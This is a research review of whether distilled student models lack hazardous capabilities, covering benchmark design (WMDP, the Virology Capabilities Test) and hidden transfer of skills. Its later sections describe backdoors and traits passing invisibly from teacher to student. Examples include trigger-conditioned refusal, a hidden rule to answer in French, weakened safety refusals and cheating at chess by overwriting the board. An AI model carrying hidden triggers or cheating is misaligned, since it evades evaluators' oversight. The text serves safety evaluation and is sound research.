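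This also explains why students that started from random weights avoided the trade-off. They had not yet learned the easy facts, and a confident teacher helped them learn those. The pretrained students had already learned most of them. The account fits the data well, but the researchers took the 67% and 5% figures from a student that had never been distilled, so the figures don't measure the effect of distillation.

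### Two knowledge tests that disagreed

He and colleagues based their modified method, Switch Distillation, on this diagnosis. In each batch of text, the student copies the teacher on the 20% of tokens where the teacher is most certain and learns from the real next token on the other 80%, as in ordinary training.

The student's average reasoning score was 44.7% with the 7-billion-parameter teacher and 42.1% with the 13-billion one, compared with 26.1% under ordinary training. In relative terms, its multiple-choice score was 19% higher than the ordinary-training score with the smaller teacher and 13% higher with the larger. Its open-recall score was about 3% lower with either teacher. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored 51.6% on MMLU, up from 43.6%, and 54.9% on TriviaQA, an open-ended trivia test, down from 56.7%.

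People would describe both MMLU and TriviaQA as tests of knowledge, yet the distilled student scored higher than the ordinary one on MMLU and slightly lower on TriviaQA. Someone who saw only one of these results would conclude that the distilled student knew more or slightly less, depending on the test. The most likely reason for the difference is that a student can partly reason its way to an answer when it is given the options, as in MMLU, but He and colleagues did not test this.

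The starting checkpoint is an even better warning for the company with the 27% student. It had been trained on 4 trillion tokens and scored 52.5% on TriviaQA, but it scored only 26.9% on MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Judged by MMLU alone, it seemed to know almost nothing. After 60 billion more tokens of ordinary training, its MMLU score had risen by nearly 17 points and its TriviaQA score by about 4. It can't have learned that much more about the world in between, so it had probably learned to handle MMLU's questions.

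Multiple-choice scores can also fall without a matching loss of facts. He and colleagues put their students through the further training that usually turns a raw model into an assistant, including two rounds of reinforcement learning. In the first round, the undistilled student's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 52.4% to 69.1%, while its MMLU score fell from 41.1% to 31.1%. Its average recall barely changed, from 28.2% to 28.1%.

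The whole sequence also narrowed or closed the recall gap that distillation had opened, while the distilled students kept their advantage in reasoning. At the end, the undistilled student averaged 27.5% on open recall. The standard distilled student averaged 27.4% with the 7-billion-parameter teacher and was about a point ahead of the undistilled student with the 13-billion-parameter teacher. Students trained with the modified method beat the undistilled student with either teacher. Every student had forgotten some facts, and the undistilled student had forgotten the most.

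A model's recall straight after distillation may change in the next stage of training. To claim that a capability is absent, evaluators therefore need to test the model that the company will release.

### Strong reasoning in three billion parameters

The students in these experiments were still weak reasoners by current standards. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, report how far a small model can go when its developers concentrate on reasoning. Their model has 3 billion parameters, small enough to fit comfortably on a laptop.

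VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition, compared with the 91.7% its report lists for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is presumably far larger. It scored 80.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The developers also gave it problems from eight programming contests held on the website LeetCode in the weeks before the report came out, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Of its 128 submissions, 123 passed every hidden test.

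VibeThinker did much less well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 70.2% against 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3.5-4B is a more informative comparison because it is only slightly bigger than VibeThinker. It scored ten points lower than VibeThinker on the AIME but six points higher on GPQA-Diamond.

VibeThinker's developers tested it themselves, and they took most of the scores for other models from those models' reports and public leaderboards. They have published the model, so others can check its scores.

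Distillation was only part of the model's training. The developers started from the pretrained weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model specialised in programming. They had unnamed "strong teacher models" write several solutions to each problem, discarded the wrong ones, and trained the student on the rest (sequence distillation). They then used reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and science, trained the model on the best solutions from its own earlier checkpoints (self-distillation), and finished with more reinforcement learning on following instructions. The reported scores are for the finished model, so they don't show how much of its ability came from the teachers.

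Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis to explain the uneven results. They argue that solving a problem with a checkable answer takes a fairly small set of procedures: searching, keeping track of constraints, and noticing and fixing mistakes. A model can use the same procedures on every problem, so they compress into few parameters. Facts don't compress this way, because knowing the boiling point of one compound is little help with the next. To cover a whole field, a model needs room for all of its facts.

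If that is right, it is plausible to claim that a small student lacks rare facts, but not that it can't reason. Calderon and colleagues' results on the smallest Gemma 3 independently support the point about facts, while the point about reasoning rests here on one model. Xu and colleagues did not vary the number of parameters while holding the training fixed. They also trained a programming model mainly on mathematics and code, so some of its weakness in science may come from that choice.

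GPQA-Diamond doesn't measure only stored facts either. VibeThinker's 70.2% is far above the 42.4% that Google reports for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which surely holds more facts but has no separate mode for writing out its reasoning before it answers. When the developers let VibeThinker write 32 solutions to each problem and check the main claims in them, its score on another mathematics contest rose from 89.3% to 95.4%, while its GPQA-Diamond score rose only from 70.2% to 72.9%. This difference does fit the hypothesis, because extra reasoning seems to help less when the model lacks a fact.

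### What reasoning traces teach

Much current distillation works like the first stage of VibeThinker's training. A teacher writes out its reasoning at length, and the student trains on this text, called a reasoning trace. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that the student mostly learns how to approach a problem, rather than the mathematics in the traces.

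The researchers had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which produced 22,222 traces with correct final answers and 25,778 with incorrect ones. They trained one copy of each student on the correct traces and another on the incorrect traces. On average across four students and five mathematics benchmarks, the copies trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct traces. The 4-billion-parameter student, for example, started at 19.1% accuracy and reached 42.8% with correct traces and 43.2% with incorrect ones.

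An example from their data helps explain this. The problem asks for the product 8/4 × 12/8 × 16/12 × ... × 2008/2004, in which nearly everything cancels. The correct trace identifies the pattern, writes out the product, cancels, and gets 502. The incorrect trace follows the same steps but starts counting at 2 instead of 1, and gets 503/2. A student that imitates either trace learns to look for a pattern and cancel.

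The students didn't simply memorise the wrong answers. When Yu and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter student on the problems for which it had seen only wrong answers, its accuracy had risen from about 13% to 34.6%. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter student on many traces for just 444 problems, all of which it could already solve in at least seven tries out of eight. Although it can have learned very little new mathematics from them, it improved on the benchmarks about as much as when it trained on 3,000 randomly chosen problems.

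They conclude that such distillation mainly teaches a model to organise what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step work. They note that the students had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and that many of the incorrect traces were nearly correct, so the result applies to traces with small errors and not to nonsense.

The improvement spread beyond mathematics, which is the most relevant result for claims of absence. After training on incorrect mathematics traces, the 4-billion-parameter student rose from 46.1% to 56.4% on MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test, and from 16.2% to 31.5% on GPQA-Diamond. Its starting score on GPQA-Diamond was well below the 25% that guessing would give, so part of that gain must come from learning to give a usable answer at all. Still, a developer that distilled only mathematical reasoning into a pretrained student, and kept biology out of the traces,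 might find that the student also got better at biology questions, because it could now use biology it had learned earlier.

Reasoning traces are less effective at extending the range of problems a student can solve. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's accuracy, which is how often a single answer is right, from its range, which is the set of problems it can solve at least once in many attempts, typically 256. When they trained a student on a teacher's answers only to questions the student could already sometimes solve, its accuracy improved a great deal, but its range did not grow and it did worse on the hardest questions. A student that DeepSeek had trained on a reported 800,000 answers from R1 improved in both accuracy and range.

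Kim and colleagues infer that the range grows only when the teacher supplies new knowledge. Their comparison can't fully establish this, because the DeepSeek student saw far more data of every kind, and the quantity may account for some of the difference. But the inference fits the results of Yu and colleagues, who mostly measured average accuracy. Together the two papers suggest that a student can learn a teacher's way of working with little training, but must get the facts needed for a field's hardest problems from somewhere else.

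### When the traces don't suit the student

Small students don't always benefit from a strong teacher. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten Qwen and Llama students, from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. Some copies trained on long traces with a lot of reconsidering and checking, and others on short, direct solutions. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

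| Student | After long traces | After short traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

The 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama students also did better with short traces, though the difference for the 3-billion student was only 0.6 points. Teacher size had a less consistent effect. The smallest students learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion one, but for students with 3 billion parameters, the larger teacher was as good or slightly better. Similarly, the 1-billion-parameter student in He et al. reasoned better after learning from the 7-billion-parameter teacher than from the 13-billion one.

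More recent results suggest that long traces remain a problem. Yu and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 26.5% in mathematics after training on the teacher's shorter traces and 20.9% after training on much longer ones. The 4-billion-parameter student did better with the longer traces, averaging 46.5% compared with 42.8% for the shorter ones.

Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack the background knowledge to follow a long argument. In support, they found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size. If their conjecture holds, recall and reasoning are not quite as separate as Xu and colleagues suggest, and a student that knows almost no virology may also be slow to learn how to reason about it.

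The difficulty looks more like a mismatch than a fixed limit. When Li and colleagues mixed one part long traces with four parts short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 45.9%, better than with either kind alone. VibeThinker has the same number of parameters, and its developers trained it on a broad range of easier material, then on very long traces, and then with reinforcement learning. So if the company's student reasons badly after copying the flagship model, the flagship may have been the wrong teacher. Someone who downloads the student could retrain it on shorter solutions from a smaller model, and the company should try this before claiming that the student can't do the reasoning.

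### What low recall implies for coding, planning and troubleshooting

Coding is the easiest case to judge because He and colleagues measured it. On 500 short programming problems, the student that continued ordinary training solved 4.8%. The student that learned from the 13-billion-parameter teacher with the modified method solved 10.0%, although its open recall was slightly worse and code was only a small part of the training data. VibeThinker shows the same pattern at a much higher level of performance. A poor score on factual questions is therefore almost no reason to expect a distilled student to program poorly, and a claim about its ability to carry out cyberattacks needs separate tests.

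Planning is harder to judge. Competition mathematics involves many dependent steps, but each problem states everything that matters and has one checkable answer. Organising a laboratory project over several weeks offers neither, and none of these experiments measured anything close to it. Xu and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with verifiable answers. Kang and colleagues' smallest agents searched poorly, which suggests that small students may plan badly for reasons other than poor recall. To claim that its student can't plan, the company would have to show this with planning tasks, because low recall is weak evidence either way.

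Troubleshooting a failed experiment takes both factual recall, to know how it should have gone, and reasoning, to find where it went wrong. If a student doesn't know the right temperature for a step, it can't notice that the written protocol has the wrong one. Low recall is therefore evidence that a student would troubleshoot poorly from memory, and the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that practice in reasoning would not make up for the gap on the hardest problems.

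A low recall score is much weaker evidence that a capability is absent when the user can supply the facts. DROP, one of the reasoning tests He and colleagues used, gives the model a paragraph and asks questions that require it to combine or count things in the text. The student scored 29.8% after ordinary training and 49.6% after modified distillation from the 7-billion-parameter teacher, which also lowered its open recall. DROP paragraphs are far simpler than a virology protocol, but this improvement in working with supplied text should still worry a developer relying on a recall test.

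The company could test reasoning and recall separately by giving its student a harmless laboratory protocol with a deliberate mistake in it, first alone and then with a reference sheet that contains every fact needed to find the mistake. If the student fails alone but succeeds with the sheet, it lacks the facts but can do the reasoning, and anyone with a textbook could use that reasoning. If it fails both times, even after training on solutions suited to its size, the company has some evidence that the reasoning is missing too.

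## Whether a student picks up abilities its training data does not show

A developer might also search the distillation data, find no hazardous biology, and conclude without running any tests that the student can't have learned any. This assumes that a student learns only what a careful reader could find in the text. Since 2025, researchers have reported several cases in which a student learned more than that, although most involve preferences or habits and only a few involve abilities.

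### Preferences passed through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) showed in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* that the basic experiment is easy to repeat. They instructed a language model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then trained a second copy of the model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of them. For several animals, this copy named that animal as its favourite more often than a copy trained on ordinary number lists did.

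The effect was larger for politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its replies, compared with 0.06% for the control student.

Nobody would have noticed this by reading the lists. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's lists from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a more elaborate method that approximately recovers the teacher's instruction from such data, even from data that hardly changed the student. But an instruction to love owls is one sentence long, and a developer worried about virology would have to detect far more than that.

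The effect is also unreliable. It was almost absent in a Ministral model, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports large differences among the 30 traits it covers. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same failure between OLMo and Qwen. A plausible reason is that two copies of one model respond similarly to training, so a student that imitates its teacher's numbers also drifts towards the teacher's other habits. This drift may depend on what the two copies learned before they separated. In the small models that *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examines, transfer between copies grew stronger as pretraining went on.

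Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student chose the wolf in 97.9% of replies under the prompt it was trained with and in 0.9% under a different one. If Nief and colleagues are right, hidden preferences in text pose little risk to a developer that trains all of a student's weights. They did not study abilities, or students that learn from the teacher's probabilities.

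### Teachers trained on the test

Mansurov and colleagues tested whether knowledge of a benchmark can pass to a student in the same way. The teacher models were a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 4 billion. The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on questions from either GPQA, the graduate-level science test, or ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

They then distilled each teacher in four ways. The data was either 3,000 number lists or answers to 3,000 general questions from the public Dolly collection, and the student learned either from the text alone or from the teacher's probabilities. Some students were fresh copies of the model the teacher had started from, and others were smaller models from the same family. All were already pretrained, and none saw a benchmark question during distillation.

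The table gives scores on GPQA Diamond, in percent. "Text" means sequence distillation and "logits" means logit distillation.

| Student | Before | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | Answers, text | Answers, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 24.20 | 27.27 | 26.26 | 27.27 | 29.80 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 26.26 | 29.80 | 29.29 | 31.31 | 29.80 |
| Gemma, 4B | 29.29 | 31.31 | 28.79 | 35.86 | 35.86 |
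| Gemma, 2B | 25.25 | 29.29 | 28.28 | 29.80 | 28.79 |

The clearest gain on ARC-Challenge came from the smallest Qwen student, which rose from 50.00% to 57.25% after training on the teacher's answers to general questions. It reached 56.31% when trained on number lists alone. Developers often search training data for benchmark questions and remove them, but they would have found none in this data.

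### How much the gains show

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the 4-billion-parameter Gemma student's rise from 29.29% to 35.86% is 13 more correct answers. Each score has a standard error of about 3 points. If the two scores were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. The other three students started within 1.3 points of the 25% expected from guessing, so some of their improvement could come from handling the format better.

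Fifteen of the sixteen changes in the table are gains, so the pattern is less likely to be luck. But students may improve after distillation for reasons unrelated to what the teacher knows. To check this, Mansurov and colleagues also distilled the smallest Qwen student from a clean teacher, which had no benchmark training. When the distillation text was lists of numbers, the clean teacher raised the student's GPQA score from 26.26% to 28.28%, and the benchmark-trained teacher raised it to 29.80%, which is three more correct answers. When the text was answers to general questions, the clean teacher produced no gain, and the benchmark-trained teacher's student got ten more questions right than the clean teacher's.

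Controls like this matter because a student can improve even when its teacher provides no useful information. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 mostly small image, audio and language models. In one control, they replaced the teacher with a target that gave every answer the same probability. Students trained with this target frequently improved more than students trained with a real teacher. When knowledge did pass from a real teacher, students tended to pick up its mistakes more than its correct answers.

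The ARC result for the smallest Qwen student is less vulnerable to these objections. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so the student gained 85 correct answers, many more than chance would usually produce. The same student scored between 47% and 52% after distillation from clean teachers. However, Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

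Neither Gemma student gained much on ARC. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the larger one, at 89.42% before distillation, had little room to improve. A simpler explanation is that its teacher scored only 88.57% after the benchmark training and so had no improvement to pass on. The 2-billion-parameter student had room to improve from its starting score of 77.82%, but it finished between 76.88% and 78.16%. The evidence from ARC therefore comes entirely from the Qwen family.

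The two benchmarks also measure different things. The GPQA teachers trained on a set that includes the Diamond questions, so their students may have picked up the answers to those questions without learning any other science. If so, an evaluator who relied on the higher score would overestimate the student's ability. *Training on the Test Model* (2024) reports a similar leak of test data from teacher to student in models that rank search results.

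The ARC teachers saw only training questions, and the researchers tested the students on different ones, so memorised answers can't explain the gain. The students may have learned some school science, or they may have become better at choosing among four options. Open-ended questions on the same science would help separate these explanations. In either case, gaining a few points on a school test is much less than acquiring a broad capability such as competence in virology.

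The smallest Qwen student is also puzzling because it was not a copy of its teacher, and subliminal learning is supposed to require that student and teacher start from the same model. Perhaps two models from one family are similar enough for it to occur, especially as Qwen's developers used distillation to improve their smaller models. If so, a company that distils its flagship into a smaller model of the same family can't rely on the difference in size to prevent hidden transfer.

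### Skills and memorised facts

The most direct evidence on abilities comes from Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*. They wanted a skill that no pretrained model could already have, so they built a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. They then trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the teacher, to predict the network's outputs. Before training, the teacher rarely even answered in the right format. After 50,000 examples, its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs.

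The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of short word lists and 10,000 answers to everyday instructions. The researchers removed everything that contained a digit or a word from the original task, and trained a fresh copy of the Qwen model on the rest. When the copy learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, it explained 38% of the variation. When it learned from the text alone, it explained none, though it learned to reply with four numbers.

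The 38% compares with 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to real examples, so the student had learned something about the network that no linear formula captures, but not much. The effect was weaker with two other random networks. The researchers got stronger transfer by training only one type of layer, which developers don't normally do.

Training on text alone strengthened a skill the student already had. The Qwen model correctly counted how often a letter occurs in a list of words 27.3% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to 95.2% on this task. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, after removing any that mentioned letters or spelling, and the copy reached 59.8%. In a parallel run with a slightly different training setup, a student rose to 44.1%, while a control trained on an ordinary teacher's answers to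 the same instructions stayed at 26.6%.

A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's data scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control. Nemotron could learn the task, since it scored 80.9% after direct training.

Behrens and Zdeborová found that memorised facts leaked from teacher to student in a language model, as they had in tiny networks. They trained a GPT-2 model to memorise a random label for each of 6,000 number sequences, with 1,000 possible labels. They then trained a student on the teacher's full probabilities for 80% of the sequences, and it got 65% of the remaining labels right, where guessing would get 0.1%. The training and test sequences were of the same kind, so the experiment resembles a developer distilling ordinary virology while leaving out the dangerous parts. In smaller networks, deleting the lowest probabilities weakened the leak, so a developer that keeps only the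 teacher's top few tokens may pass on less.

The value of inspecting the training data therefore depends on the method of distillation. Clean data is weak evidence that a student lacks its teacher's knowledge if it learned from the probabilities of a closely related teacher, but considerably better evidence that it got no hidden ability from that teacher if it learned from the text of an unrelated one. Even in the first case, researchers who were trying to pass on a new skill transferred only a fraction of one narrow skill. Nobody has shown that knowledge of a field as broad as virology can pass to a student through unrelated data.

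### Behaviour that appears only after a trigger

Mansurov and colleagues ran the same four kinds of distillation with teachers that had a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when the prompt contains a certain trigger. These teachers refused almost every request that contained the trigger and answered the rest normally.

Students that learned from text hardly picked this up, refusing 1.72% of triggered requests on average, slightly less than the original models' 2.19%. Learning from the teacher's probabilities on the general questions had a much bigger effect. With a trigger made of common words, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma student refused 85.5% of triggered requests and the smallest Qwen student refused 19.0%. These experiments trained all the weights, so Nief and colleagues' objection to subliminal learning doesn't apply to them. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De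 Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) also found that most existing backdoors do not survive distillation but specially designed ones can.

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how widely each kind of training changes a teacher's output. Benchmark training shifts the teacher's probabilities a little almost everywhere, so even sampled text contains traces of it. A backdoor changes those probabilities very little when the trigger is absent, and a single sampled token shows less of that change than the full set of probabilities does.

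Their students saw only 3,000 examples, and training on text may take far more. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt included a woman's name. Students trained on 90,000 number lists and the teacher's probabilities answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts. A student trained on text alone first did so after about 3.4 million examples and peaked at 17.0%. No student answered in French without a woman's name in the prompt, so an evaluator who didn't know the rule would have missed the behavior.

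### Measuring how much behaviour passes

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a change in the teacher reaches the student. They weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests by altering the models' internal activations. They then collected the teachers' answers to harmless prompts and trained students of the same model on them. With $t$ for the teacher's rate of unsafe replies and $s$ for the student's, they define the transfer ratio as

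$$\tau = \frac{s_{\text{altered}} - s_{\text{control}}}{t_{\text{altered}} - t_{\text{original}}}$$

The ratio $\tau$ is 0 if nothing passed from teacher to student and 1 if the student changed as much as the teacher. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher's rate of unsafe replies rose from 4% to 92%. Its student's rate was 60%, compared with 6% for a control student, so $\tau$ is 54/88, or about 0.61. The Llama student's ratio at that setting was 0.32. With a milder change, the Llama teacher gave unsafe replies 45% of the time and its student 5%. Each rate comes from 100 test prompts, so small differences could be due to chance.

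Behaviour can also pass between model families. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one Qwen teacher to accept harm to people when that helped it reach a goal, and another to avoid harm. Both teachers answered the same science and reasoning questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. They then trained students from other model families on these answers and had them choose between a goal and someone's safety. An IBM Granite student avoided harm in 51.5% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 28.1% after learning from the other. The difference shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers left out the roughly 2% of tokens on which the teachers disagreed, or had another model rewrite the answers. With a Mistral teacher, the effect was weaker and less consistent.

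These results concern a student's inclinations, and accepting more harm does not make a student better at causing it. Tang and Yen found that their students improved on MMLU-Pro, whose questions were in the distillation data, but that their scores on GPQA Diamond mostly changed little. Evaluators should still expect a student's refusal rate to depend partly on its teacher.

A change in inclination can look like a new ability. Dubiński and colleagues used number lists to pass on a habit of cheating at chess against a computer opponent, for example by overwriting the position on the board. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, but the original model already did so in 10.9%, which suggests that the students became more inclined to use an ability they already had.

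### What the student knew before distillation

A pretrained student can have abilities that its distillation data doesn't show, even without a hidden signal. Any biology that DeepSeek's students had learned as Qwen and Llama models was in their weights before R1 generated the distillation data, so an evaluator could read all 800,000 of R1's answers and learn very little about that knowledge.

The 4-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 89.42% on ARC before distillation and between 88.91% and 90.19% afterwards, across the four methods tested. In two of the four cases, the distillation data consisted only of numbers. That data contained no science, yet the student still answered about nine in ten school science questions correctly.

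Distillation may also lower such a score without removing the knowledge, as in the Korean experiment. To argue for absence from data alone, a developer would therefore have to inspect the pretraining data too. O'Brien and colleagues could do this because they had filtered that data themselves. A company that builds on Qwen or Llama can't, because their developers have not published the full pretraining data.

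The company can, however, test the pretrained model before distillation, using the same questions and elicitation it will later use on the student. Suppose the pretrained model scored 45% on the hazardous-biology questions and the student now scores 27%. The student may well still have much of that knowledge, and the company should run a relearning test before claiming otherwise. If the pretrained model also scored about 27%, even after fine-tuning and with tools, the student is less likely to have hidden knowledge from pretraining, and the company can concentrate on what the flagship model may have passed on.

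## Whether a narrow benchmark can stand for a broad capability

The company can learn whether the score changed by testing the pretrained model and the student on the same hazardous-biology questions. To claim that the student lacks a broad capability, such as competence in virology, it must also show that those questions represent the whole field.

### How researchers write a hazard benchmark

Several of the experiments described so far used WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They started with threat models, which set out the steps an attacker would go through and where a language model might help, and then wrote questions that an attacker might face along the way. At least two experts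 from different organisations checked each question.

The public test deliberately leaves out the knowledge that worried the team most, because publishing questions about it would have helped attackers. The team asked instead about precursors (earlier research that the dangerous work builds on), neighbours (less sensitive topics close to a sensitive one) and components (single parts of what an attacker would need). They dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, and in biology and chemistry two further experts checked every question for sensitive material.

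The 2024 WMDP paper reports 4,157 questions, 1,520 of them in biology. Later researchers often use a smaller version. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 3,668 questions, with 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Two developers who both report a WMDP score may therefore have used different questions.

Li and colleagues claim that a model with a low score "likely" lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They are more cautious about high scores, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. Part of their evidence comes from a private test of 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive. Two models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

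This is decent evidence that the public questions can stand for more sensitive questions of the same type. But it comes from only two models and one unlearning method, and the same team wrote both sets of questions in the same format. The evidence also doesn't show that either set predicts how well a model would help someone in a laboratory.

The usual way of scoring WMDP may also underestimate distilled students. The evaluator's software counts whichever letter the model gives the highest probability, out of A, B, C and D, as the model's answer. The AI company Reflection AI still scored the chemistry questions this way in 2026. The model writes nothing, so it can't refuse, but it also can't reason before answering. A student that learned from reasoning traces might do considerably better if it could work through the options.

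### A more practical test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers laboratory methods and how to fix failed experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, and they left out explicitly hazardous material. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the July 2026 version has 279 questions, of which 172 need images and 107 are text only.

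Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model must select all the correct ones and no others. Four statements allow 16 possible selections, so a blind guess is right about 6% of the time, and with ten statements this falls to about 0.1%. Guessing therefore helps a student much less than it would on a test with four options and one correct answer, where a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

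However, this strict marking can hide partial knowledge. Suppose a student judges 70% of individual statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and its mistakes are independent. It would get only about 12% of six-statement questions right. An evaluator who wants to show that a capability is absent should also report the student's accuracy on individual statements.

Reflection AI ran the text-only questions on its own model, Beam, and twelve other open-weight models. The table shows the result alongside four other biology tests from the same report. In the last test, models work as agents, with tools, on a DNA design task.

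| Test | Questions or tasks | Human reference | Beam | Best model | Beam's rank of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8 |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 8 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 107 | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% | 3 (tied) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 1 |
| DNA design (agentic) | 10 | none given | 82.1% | 100% | 11 |

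The best open-weight models now score more than twice as high as human experts on the text-only virology questions. The human scores are only a rough guide, because on some of these tests the experts answered only the questions closest to their own specialities.

Beam came first on one biology test and eleventh on another, so a single benchmark would have given a poor idea of how it compares with other models. Some of the difference is noise, since the top five models on the pathogen test were within one percentage point of each other and the DNA test has only ten tasks. Beam solved all ten at least once in three attempts. Its developers distilled two specialised teachers into it at the end of training, so Beam is also a distilled student, though a very large one. The results do not show that distillation caused the uneven scores.

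Low scores on these tests can have causes other than a lack of knowledge. Reflection AI marked refusals on the virology test as wrong answers and didn't count them separately. Some models also copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template. The evaluators noticed and removed it, but otherwise the marking software would have treated those models' answers as missing.

### What a failed test implies

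A clean result on a narrow test shows that a broad capability is absent only if the capability requires success on the tested skill. Let $B$ stand for "the student has the broad capability" and $T$ for "the student can do what the test asks". The argument is

$$B \Rightarrow T, \qquad \neg T, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg B$$

A clean result with good elicitation supports only the second premise, that the student can't do the tasks in the test. The first premise, that anything with the broad capability could do them, has to be supported by knowledge of the field.

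Among schoolchildren, good writers are usually good spellers, so a teacher could use a spelling test to make a fair guess at who writes well. But good writing doesn't require good spelling. A child who spells badly may write an excellent story, and with a spell-checker nobody would notice the bad spelling. A teaching method that skipped spelling could therefore produce children who write well but spell badly.

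Experts answered only 21.1% of the text-only questions on the Virology Capabilities Test correctly, which shows how easily the first premise can fail. If a student model scored 15%, its developer could hardly conclude that it lacks competence in virology. A threshold for absence would have to be well below the expert score, and the developer would need some reason to think a competent model could not score below it.

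WMDP's questions meet the condition to different degrees. Components come closest, because an attacker who needs a certain part and can't get it elsewhere will fail without it. An attacker who has to develop something from scratch needs the precursors, but one who has found a complete account may not. Neighbours needn't meet the condition at all, since a model could know a sensitive topic without knowing a less sensitive one related to it. Li and colleagues use cybersecurity to illustrate components and biology to illustrate precursors. The company tested its student on biology.

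Whether a skill is necessary also depends on who is using the student. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an attacker's resources to a ladder with some rungs missing. A trained biologist starts with rungs that a novice lacks, and an AI model adds to the risk when it supplies a missing one. Someone who already has textbooks may not need the student's factual recall.

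Some skills are much more likely than factual recall to be necessary for a broad capability. A student model probably couldn't troubleshoot an experiment if it couldn't follow a simple written protocol. Failing at that easy task after good elicitation would therefore be stronger evidence that the model lacks the broad capability than failing a hundred difficult questions about rare facts.

### A surrogate that may not suit distilled students

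Few skills are necessary for a broad capability, so evaluators mostly rely on correlation. Medical researchers do something similar with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcome they care about. For example, a trial can measure blood pressure within weeks and use it to stand in for strokes, which may take years to occur.

Kaur applies this idea to AI safety tests. A surrogate supports claims about an outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population the claims are about. For example, a new drug might lower blood pressure in an unusual way and prevent no strokes. If doctors approved it because lower blood pressure had been a good predictor of fewer strokes with older drugs, they would be making a mistake.

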